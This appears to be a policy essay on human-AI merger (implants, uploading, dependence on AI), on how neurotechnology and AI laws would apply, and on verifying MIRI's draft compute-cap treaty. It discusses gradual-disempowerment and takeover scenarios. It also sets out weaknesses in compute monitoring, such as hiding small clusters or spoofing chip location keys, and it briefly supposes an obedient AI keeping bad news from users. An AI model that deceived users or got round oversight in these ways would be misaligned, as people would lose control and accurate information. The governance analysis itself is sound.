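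Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) counted 21 Neuralink participants in January 2026. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reported more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration let the company begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, and Neuralink gets more attention than its numbers justify. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) described it as far behind some older companies.

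#### Moving a cursor

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which reflects how quickly and accurately a person selects targets on a screen. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three people in a 2017 Stanford study scored between 1.4 and 3.7. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 in October 2026. According to Tesla North, able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10. Laboratories use different tasks, so these comparisons are rough.

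Neuralink also reduced the time users spend calibrating the system. Brain signals drift, so the software that decodes them gradually becomes less accurate. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some decoders then lasted weeks instead of days, and some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

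Musk has predicted that data rates will exceed the old record by orders of magnitude. So far, the best rate has roughly tripled in nine years. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but this benchmark measures how much information the hardware can carry, not how fast a person can communicate through it.

#### Speech

For people who can no longer speak, surgeons put electrodes in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. The person tries to talk, and software works out the words. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that a person with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, had reached 75 words per minute in the first week. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the company has not said whether this was a peak or an average, or whether it had chosen the sentences in advance.

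The most useful result comes from the University of California, Davis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with ALS who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences, rated 92% of them as at least mostly correct, and kept a full-time job.

*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives rates for healthy people. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard.

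| Method | Words per minute | Accuracy or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | |
| San Francisco speech implant (2023) | 78 | Vocabulary of 1,024 words |
| Neuralink speech implant, first week (2026) | 75 | 5.8% of words wrong |
| Stanford speech implant (2023) | 62 | 23.8% of words wrong |
| Davis speech implant, at home (2026) | 56 | Under 1% of words wrong in formal tests |
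| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | |
| Typing by implant | 22 | 1.6% of words wrong |

The best speech implants are faster than typing on a phone but less than half as fast as talking. They make an enormous difference to someone who is paralysed, but a healthy person would gain nothing from one because they could speak to the AI instead.

All these devices read from the brain. A merger would probably also require sending information into it, so that the AI's knowledge reached a person as thoughts. Cochlear implants already send sound signals to the hearing nerve, but progress beyond that is slow. In June 2025 Musk said Neuralink's first vision implants were six to twelve months away. Sixteen months later the company had not announced implanting one in a person, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*.

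#### Merge Labs

Altman is now trying to build the technology himself. He co-founded Merge Labs, which emerged in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. His co-founders include Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at Caltech, and Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, who previously worked on ultrasound devices for the brain.

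Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, and pushing them deeper can damage tissue and cause scarring that weakens the signal. Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain and still distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across. Ultrasound picks up neurons' activity less clearly than an electrode beside them does, so the company plans to make that activity easier to detect by adding proteins to the neurons. It has not explained how it would deliver the proteins, but the likely method is gene therapy.

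No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. An early device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might be worn outside the head. The company will begin with medical trials and expects the work to take many years.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that interfaces will give everyone a natural way to interact with AI, and that AI will speed up research on them and infer people's intentions from noisy signals. AI may well help, but by the time it can solve these problems quickly, people may already be living alongside something close to superintelligence.

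### Whether a faster link would be enough

A word chosen from a vocabulary of 125,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, so ordinary conversation carries at most about 45 bits per second. At that rate, transmitting the one terabyte of weights in a large open model would take more than 5,000 years. A computer with a fast internet connection could send the same file in a few hours. If Merge Labs succeeds, a better interface might narrow this gap a great deal, but people would still have to think of something to send.

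The brain then limits the merged person's speed, just as the slowest part limits partly automated research. If the brain still does a tenth of the work, the combination can be at most ten times as fast as the person alone. An AI without a human attached has no such limit. Cutting the brain's share to a thousandth would raise the limit to a thousand times, but the machine would then do nearly all the thinking.

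Hugo de Garis argued long ago that the biological part of a hybrid would become so insignificant that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that even Kurzweil thought connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

A decent reply is that a person might contribute only the goals and leave the rest to the machine, much as a chief executive does a tiny share of a company's work and still decides what it does. But this works only if the machine pursues those goals faithfully, which is the alignment problem again. The person could also give instructions by speaking, so it isn't clear why they would need an implant.

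Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest an artificial extension that works on the same principles as the brain and gradually becomes part of it. Someone whose mind grew this way might keep roughly human values. This seems the most attractive form of merger, but nobody knows how to build such an extension, and it may be slower than an AI that doesn't have to imitate a brain.

Uploading would remove the biological limit altogether. An uploaded person could run on faster hardware, copy themselves, and test changes to their mind on a copy first. A team of uploaded researchers could do years of AI safety work in months. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising kind of enhancement. However, the team would have enormous power, so everyone else would need very good reasons to trust it.

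The main difficulty is that, without a long delay to AI, uploads will almost certainly arrive too late to protect anyone from the first superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, compared uploading to turning a living bird into a passenger aircraft while keeping it alive and healthy, which is much harder than learning the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy offer an opposing analogy, that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a house than to design one. That was a fair point in 2015, but AI has since begun to do part of the research at leading laboratories, and nobody has uploaded a human brain.

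### Whether competition would leave anything human

Even a merger that worked might not last. Economists would expect employers to prefer the most productive minds, which might not be the most human ones. The economist Robin Hanson imagined employers copying uploaded people who worked hard and didn't mind being copied. In his scenario, after many rounds of copying, most uploads would not mind being deleted as long as another copy remained, and few would want children in the ordinary way.

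Nick Bostrom feared a loss that would be harder to notice, in which people might hand over one skill after another to non-conscious external modules until they no longer experienced anything. Humour, love and parenthood helped humans survive in the past, but they might be useless to an uploaded worker and gradually disappear. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention the possibility, from Sotala's earlier work, that minds might join together for the benefits until most people were no longer separate individuals.

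These predictions fit uploads much better than implants. A person with an implant cannot quickly make a thousand copies of themselves, so selection would be far slower. But Ball's worry applies to implants too. If a lawyer with an implant does ten times as much work, other lawyers will have to get one or find another job, and they will face the same pressure with each upgrade.

Change is not in itself a disaster. Medieval Europeans would find many modern values shocking, but few people today want to return to medieval ones. Societies also restrict competition when they dislike its results. Sports bodies, for example, ban performance-enhancing drugs. Such rules might preserve much of human life within a single country. Like a ban on AI, they would be harder to keep if rival countries or companies gained a large advantage by breaking them.

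### Whether the merged person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that merging with AI could amount to suicide. If a person is essentially a living organism, replacing the brain kills them. Even if a person is instead a pattern of memories and character, a radical enhancement might alter the pattern so much that the result would be someone else. Either way, a person who tried to become superintelligent might die and be replaced by a new being with their memories.

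Others reply that gradual change preserves a person. If a surgeon replaced one neuron with an artificial one that did exactly the same job, the patient would surely survive. The same would be true of the next neuron and the one after that, and there is no obvious point at which the patient would die. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended this kind of view. A forty-year-old also has very different abilities and beliefs from the four-year-old they were, so people already survive large changes in ordinary life.

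The reply is fairly convincing for replacements that leave the mind as it was. It is less convincing for enhancement, because many small changes can add up to a large one. To keep up with a superintelligence, a person would have to change far more than a child does while growing up, probably within a few years. So gradual replacement is safest for a person who stays much the same, but that person could not keep up with the AI.

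Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that, for extinction risk, it may not matter much whether uploads are the same people as the originals, or are conscious at all, because a group of uploads that protected humanity from dangerous AI would be useful either way. That is correct if a few volunteers merge to defend everyone else, but it offers no reassurance if everyone merges, because nobody else would be left to defend.

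People also could not settle whether a person survives uploading by asking the first uploads. An upload with all of a dead woman's memories would sincerely say that the woman had survived, whether or not she had.

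## Whether limits on AI research would also prevent a merger

A ban on superintelligence would leave most research on human-AI merger legal, because governments regulate AI and brain devices separately. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a brain implant can be sold, while other agencies make the rules on frontier models. States also treat the subjects separately. At least 28 had some kind of AI regulation by July 2025, apart from the few laws protecting brain data, according to Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025). Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, says in the article that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect the data but do not regulate AI that might use it. The EU's AI Act covers brain devices to a small extent, since it bans some AI that manipulates people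 subliminally, and its preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means of doing so.

### Implants

Brain implants rely on AI to interpret the signals they pick up, so a very broad law on AI could affect them, but a compute cap almost certainly would not. Neuralink trained its latest decoding model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, or 180 million seconds. Suppose the company cut each second into 50 slices and trained a model with a billion weights, which is probably a generous guess. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per slice, so one pass through the recordings would need about 5 × 10^19 operations. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations. Even a hundred passes would use less than a thousandth of that.

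A ban that kept a superintelligence from being built would also keep people from merging with one. People could still connect their brains to weaker models, but they would have less reason to, since the main reason Altman and Musk give for merging is to keep up with the machines that the ban would prevent. People with implants would still compete with people without them.

#### How the FDA judges an implant

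Before testing a new implant in people, a company needs an investigational device exemption, which the FDA describes as permission to use an unapproved device in a clinical study to collect safety and effectiveness data. A small feasibility study usually comes before the pivotal trial. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, according to its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*. A permanent brain implant would normally fall into the highest class, so the company would have to give reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective for its stated purpose.

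That purpose has so far been medical. The agency's guidance for these studies, *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021), covers implants that restore lost movement or sensation. Officials weigh what a patient would gain against risks such as bleeding, infection and broken hardware.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve each trial. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board member who believed that implants would eventually end the human species would therefore have to ignore that belief when voting. The rule makes sense for most medicine, because a committee at one hospital is badly placed to decide humanity's future and could deny patients a treatment based on a guess. But as a result, nobody in the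 approval process is responsible for considering how merger would affect humanity.

The FDA could still keep implants from healthy people for a long time. Healthy people have no lost ability to restore, so brain surgery offers them less benefit for the same risk, and the agency could reasonably refuse to approve an implant sold for enhancement. This barrier will weaken if surgery becomes safer and the devices become more useful. Some healthy people might also get around it, because American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA never reviewed. A healthy customer might find a surgeon willing to implant a device approved for paralysis.

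### Laws written for the brain

None of the main laws and agreements written specifically for neurotechnology forbids healthy adults from enhancing themselves. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the broadest of these, a recommendation, in November 2025. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, it opposes using neurotechnology to enhance healthy children's performance. For adults, it says only that laws on enhancement should not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. The recommendation is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* points out.

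The recommendation also says that workers must be free to refuse neurotechnology and to stop using it at any time. That partly answers Dean Ball's worry that people will be unable to opt out. This freedom would stop an employer from ordering staff to wear a headset, but it would not help someone who lost their job because a colleague with an implant worked faster.

Chile went further than most countries in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who championed the amendment, bought a headset that records the brain's electrical activity from the American company Emotiv, which kept his recordings. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. This was a privacy case, but the amendment also instructs legislators to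 set conditions and restrictions on the use of technology on people. They could probably use it to forbid some kinds of enhancement.

#### American states

Six American states now have laws on neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists laws from Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's governor signed another on 2 September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

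Most of these laws rely on consent. From January 2027, Delaware will require companies to get people's permission before processing their neural data. In Montana, companies often need separate permission for each purpose and each outside company that receives the data, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). These rules help protect people from companies that would sell their brain recordings, but they cannot prevent a voluntary merger, because anyone who wants an implant will agree to the terms.

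Vermont's law differs from the others. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to protection from "neurotechnological interventions of the mind", with no exception for people who want such interventions. Read literally, that might cover every implant. But the same list includes a right to change one's own decisions about neurotechnology, which makes little sense if the law forbids people to choose it. The act defines none of these terms and sets no penalties. An earlier version, the Vermont House's *H.814* (2026), would have prohibited anyone from collecting neural data through a brain-computer interface, with limited exceptions. Implants cannot work without collecting such data, so their legality would have depended on those exceptions. Legislators left the prohibition out of the final act.

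#### The MIND Act and China's plan

US Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the *MIND Act* in September 2025. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $10 million and a year to study neural data, and would limit how federal agencies use neurotechnology. The FTC would have to recommend prohibiting some uses even when people consent, so the study could in theory lead to a ban on enhancement. That seems unlikely, because the bill's examples concern manipulation and privacy, and the FTC would also recommend ways to help the industry, such as tax credits and faster approval.

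Congress has not passed any law of this kind, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). The FTC also could not easily enforce a ban on implants because it has no power to regulate medical devices directly, as Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

China is trying to speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces. In the summer of 2025, seven government bodies announced a plan to achieve breakthroughs by 2027 and build an internationally competitive industry by 2030. The plan includes consumer and industrial uses as well as medical ones. If healthy Chinese workers began using interfaces that made them more productive, other governments would find it harder to forbid the devices at home.

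### Dependence

Merger by dependence requires no surgery and may not require superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improved slowly and no AI system tried to seize power.

The argument starts from the ways people keep society working in their interest. Some are deliberate, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. Others work because society depends on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, so companies mostly make things people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and officials can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, and societies that adopted the worst of them tended to fail.

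If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, society depends less on them. People earn less, so companies have less reason to serve them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies can neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. AI systems can produce most of the media, keep lonely people company and spread ideas that would once have died out with their followers. Businesses and governments that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't.

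Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version in which people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but decide very little. In their severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities and may die out.

The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If a government taxes AI profits to give everyone an income, people can eat, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. If the government decides what AI may publish in order to protect people from manipulative media, it gains more control over what they believe.

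No particular model or training run causes all this, so a law has no obvious target. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly finds that gradual loss of control involves many AI systems and no single defining event. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen after training, through decisions about how society uses AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

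#### Whether the argument is right

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes several good objections. People might stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and receive the profits. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and they are few enough to agree on a response. The post therefore predicts that a small number of people will end up with power, unless the AI is misaligned. It rates the disempowerment of everyone by well-aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

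In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asks why, if people were starving while golden statues were built to AI gods, no politician would win an election by promising to stop the building. Another replies that users cannot rely on AI for wisdom they lack. If people would rather not hear bad news, an obedient AI may keep it from them.

The objections make human extinction by this route look much less likely, at least if alignment works. But most people would be just as dependent, and nearly as powerless, under a few hundred owners as under the machines.

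*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) also criticises such scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out conflict and organised resistance. People may react to what they expect AI to do well before it does it. In 2026, campaigners demanded a worldwide moratorium and members of Congress wrote a bill to ban superintelligence, which supports his point. However, strikes and protests work partly because companies and governments need the people taking part. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will be most effective early, while companies and governments still need people. That is a reason to reject the Alignment Forum post's suggestion to wait for the problems to appear.

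#### Whether a freeze at today's models would stop it

A ban limited to superintelligence would do little to prevent dependence on AI, because an employer can replace a worker with AI that is only about as good if it is cheaper. To prevent dependence, the law would have to stop AI from reaching human level. The Sanders-Casar bill seems to do this, since its September summary covers systems that match people.

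Freezing AI at its present abilities would probably help more. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simple model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. If the model is roughly right, the law would have to stop progress while people still do a good deal of necessary work. That still seems possible in late 2026, since OpenAI's agents fail at most of the longer research tasks that its staff give them.

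Under a freeze on new models, companies could still find more uses for existing ones by connecting them to more software, running more copies and reorganising offices around them. People could also become attached to AI companions without better models. A freeze would therefore probably keep people economically necessary but let them become much more dependent on AI than they are now.

Limits on AI use would address this more directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI-generated income. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading rules that cost them more, and a country that adopts the rules alone may fall behind. Co-author David Krueger still thinks the priority is an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Krueger (2026) writes that other measures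 might reduce the risk of extinction, "but not to an acceptable level".

### Uploading

To upload someone, researchers would have to preserve the brain, record its structure down to the connections between neurons, and trace those connections with software. They would also have to learn how each kind of neuron behaves, because a map of the connections does not show how the brain changes from moment to moment. Then they would need a computer powerful enough to run the simulation.

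Researchers are a very long way from mapping a whole human brain in detail. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so data from mapping it the same way would fill about 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives.

Most of this work is ordinary neuroscience, which governments fund because it may help patients. A ban on superintelligence would hardly affect it directly, since software that traces neurons does not need to be good at anything else. Progress might be slower, though, without powerful AI to help with the research.

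A cap on training compute would not apply to a finished upload either, because the scan supplies the numbers that a training run would otherwise produce. If a law also counted the computing needed to run a system, an upload could exceed the cap just by continuing to run. An upload that needed 10^18 operations a second, which is near the low end of common estimates, would reach 10^25 operations after about 116 days.

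A ban that defines superintelligence by performance might accidentally cover uploads, since an upload of a capable person would match human thinking in every area. But federal law already defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans. A court using that definition might decide that an upload is not AI because it has its own objectives.

The MIND Act comes closer than most proposals to dealing with uploading. It would require the FTC to recommend standards for "computational models of the brain" and separate consent for using neural data in them. But the bill defines neural data as measurements of the nervous system's activity. A scan of a dead, preserved brain would record only its structure, so the recommendations might not apply. UNESCO's definition of neural data also includes structure.

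The most immediate legal obstacle is homicide law rather than technology policy, because using today's detailed scanning methods on a living person would destroy the brain. Scanning volunteers after death would raise far fewer legal problems.

### Four combinations of law

Legislators could restrict AI, enhancement, both or neither. In the table, restricting AI means halting frontier development, and restricting enhancement means banning uploading and allowing implants only for patients.

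| Policy | Implants | Uploading | Dependence | Danger from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI only | Spread as surgery improves | Stays legal, probably slower | Deepens with existing models | Falls while the halt lasts, but fast uploads could bring it back |
| Restrict enhancement only | Reach patients only | Stops where governments enforce the law | Deepens as AI improves | Remains |
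| Restrict both | Reach patients only | Stops where governments enforce the law | Deepens with existing models | Falls while the halt lasts |
| Restrict neither | Spread as surgery improves | Probably comes after superintelligence | Deepens as AI improves | Remains |

Restricting only AI could make a deep merger more likely in the long run, because a halt lasting several decades would give researchers time to develop uploading. People who favour merger therefore have a good reason to support a halt. Some who fear AI would also welcome the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for making human researchers more intelligent during a halt so that they have a better chance of solving alignment. But a team of uploads running a thousand times faster than ordinary people would be something like a superintelligence, and a cap on AI training would not stop anyone from creating it.

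Restricting only enhancement is harder to justify. Someone who thinks merging would protect nobody might still want to spare workers the pressure to have brain surgery. But AI would remain just as dangerous, and if Altman is right about merger, people would lose their best defence against it.

Restricting both AI research and human-AI merger comes closest to what Bill Joy wanted. The two would need very different kinds of enforcement, because inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a clinic with one operating theatre. The law would also have to distinguish treatment from enhancement, even though both might use the same device. A rule about who may have an implant would be clearer than a rule about what it can do, but healthy people who wanted one could travel to a country that allowed it.

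If laws restricted neither AI research nor merging, people would be free to merge but might never get a useful chance to, because superintelligence will probably arrive before any implant or upload that could keep up with it.

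## Whether a limit on AI research can be checked

All of these laws assume that someone can tell whether AI developers are obeying them. This matters most between countries, since each has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 has the most detailed plan for verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. They wrote the draft for the United States and China to sign first, and borrowed much of it from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They believe it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it at once.

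### MIRI's draft agreement

#### Training

The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and the Sanders-Casar bill. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using these models but could not give any of them more than 10^23 operations of further training.

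Developers would need permission for any training run that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but not for smaller runs. To get it, they would show their code and data to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. The office could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if it looked dangerous. It could also make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

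Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead cap the computing power used for training, and set the cap low to allow for that uncertainty and for more efficient training.

#### Chips

The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered building that inspectors could visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Owners could keep their chips, but many smaller clusters would have to move into bigger data centres, where their owners would use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors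 certified its destruction.

Monitors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a registered building. There are few places to watch, because Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. A factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

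Inspectors would also check what the registered chips were doing. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

#### Inspections and breaches

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The other country would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

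A serious weakness of this part of the draft is that either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own soil. Every member of the governing council must agree to an inspection, and those two countries would be the only members at first. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. That removes the veto, but the two governments might refuse to join an agency that could outvote them. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep watching each other with their own spies and satellites, so refusing an inspection would at least look suspicious.

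A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Under the draft, any unauthorised training above the limits would be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. One oversized experiment by a company could therefore give a foreign government an argument for using force, which would have to be proportionate.

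Whether five days is too long depends on how far above the cap a run must be to be dangerous. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take nearly four months, which would give other countries time to act.

### A worked example

Suppose a group owns 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep without registering them, and wants to train a model up to the cap. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume the group gets half the 8-bit speed, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic.

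1. The cluster performs 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.
2. It therefore needs 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16), or about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, to reach the cap.
3. That is 731 days, or two years.

Few groups would run a cluster for two years to get a model that was below the frontier when they started. But the cluster would reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in 7.3 days, so the draft could not reliably prevent secret medium-sized runs. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

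Now suppose that researchers find methods ten times as efficient. A model that used to take 10^24 operations to train now takes 10^23, so the same 16 chips can train it in 73 days. After another tenfold gain, they can train it in about a week. The cluster would still need two years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations, but a group that ran it that long would have a model that once took 10^26 operations to train.

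### Finding the chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. Each H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, the power lines and the heat. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, which is too little for satellites to detect.

| Method | What it can show | Smallest cluster for which it is very useful | State in 2026 |
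|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Large buildings, substations, heat | 10,000 H100s | In use |
| Electricity records | Unexplained demand for power | 10,000 H100s | Records exist |
| Sales and shipping records | Who bought chips | 16 H100s | Records exist, except for smuggled chips |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are there, and whether they leave | 100 H100s | Usable now, with access |
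| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, training and research | 16 H100s | Usable now |
| Devices on the chip | Location, and perhaps the kind of work | Of some use for small clusters | Prototypes |

*Cluster sizes are Scher and colleagues' ratings for checks by foreign governments.*

The rating for sales records looks too generous. Scher and colleagues consider these records more useful to foreign inspectors, who might see only samples, than to a country's own police, who could read all of them. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

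The timetable has a similar problem. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 is expected to take up to two years. By then, even the smallest of these clusters could have reached the cap.

This matters less if small clusters cannot work together. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so it is much easier inside one building. But researchers are getting better at distributed training, in which distant groups of chips train one model over ordinary networks. If they succeed, many small clusters could replace one large one, and inspectors would have to look for all of them. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres.

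### Seeing what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one, preferably without seeing the owner's secrets. Scher and Thiergart think power consumption alone would probably not reveal this if a government were trying to hide it.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips running a model for users receive questions and send back text, which takes very little bandwidth. During training, groups of chips have to share their corrections to the model's weights, and a full set of corrections can be as large as the model itself. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but give each group only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still answer customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This needs only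 small changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to check that nobody added a faster cable.

Inspectors could also audit what the chips compute. The operator would record every job, and the inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs elsewhere to check that the records were accurate. If accurate records accounted for nearly all of the chips' time, too little would be left for a forbidden run. But both countries would have to trust the computers that repeated the jobs, because those computers would handle secret code and data.

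A chip could report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" built into hardware to prevent forbidden AI computations. Some chips would work only with a valid licence, some would connect only to a fixed set of other chips, and some would enforce a limit on total operations. The paper compares this to taking tax out of wages before the worker is paid, and compares inspections to a later audit. The plan also includes a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and export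 controls. The paper acknowledges that much of the hardware is not ready.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years later, Barnett writes that chip monitoring is still limited to prototypes and demonstrations. The monitoring would also have to withstand attack by a government that had the chips in its own laboratories.

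In 2026, a serious check would require inspectors to enter buildings. Governments have accepted such inspections before. Under the START I treaty on nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of inspections within a few years, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Military data centres would be the hardest case. The draft allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which is probably necessary to get governments to sign, but a government would be most likely to hide a project at those sites.

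### How long a compute cap holds

Suppose a dangerous model would take *M* times as many operations as the cap allows, and each year developers need *g* times less compute for the same result. If nobody lowers the cap, it keeps out the dangerous model for

*t* = log *M* ÷ log *g* years.

The table applies this to a cap of 10^24, using the slow and fast ends of the range Barnett cites.

| Operations a dangerous model would take today | Cap holds if methods improve threefold a year | Cap holds if they improve sixtyfold a year |
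|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10^26 | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 10^27 | 6.3 years | 20 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. The slow column seems to fit the recent past better, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Even in that column, the cap would last only years, while MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

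Lowering the cap helps only while inspectors can find the clusters that matter. If methods improve threefold a year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unregistered shrinks just as fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After about two and a half years, governments would have to register single chips, and Scher and colleagues list the date for that as "never" in their timetable.

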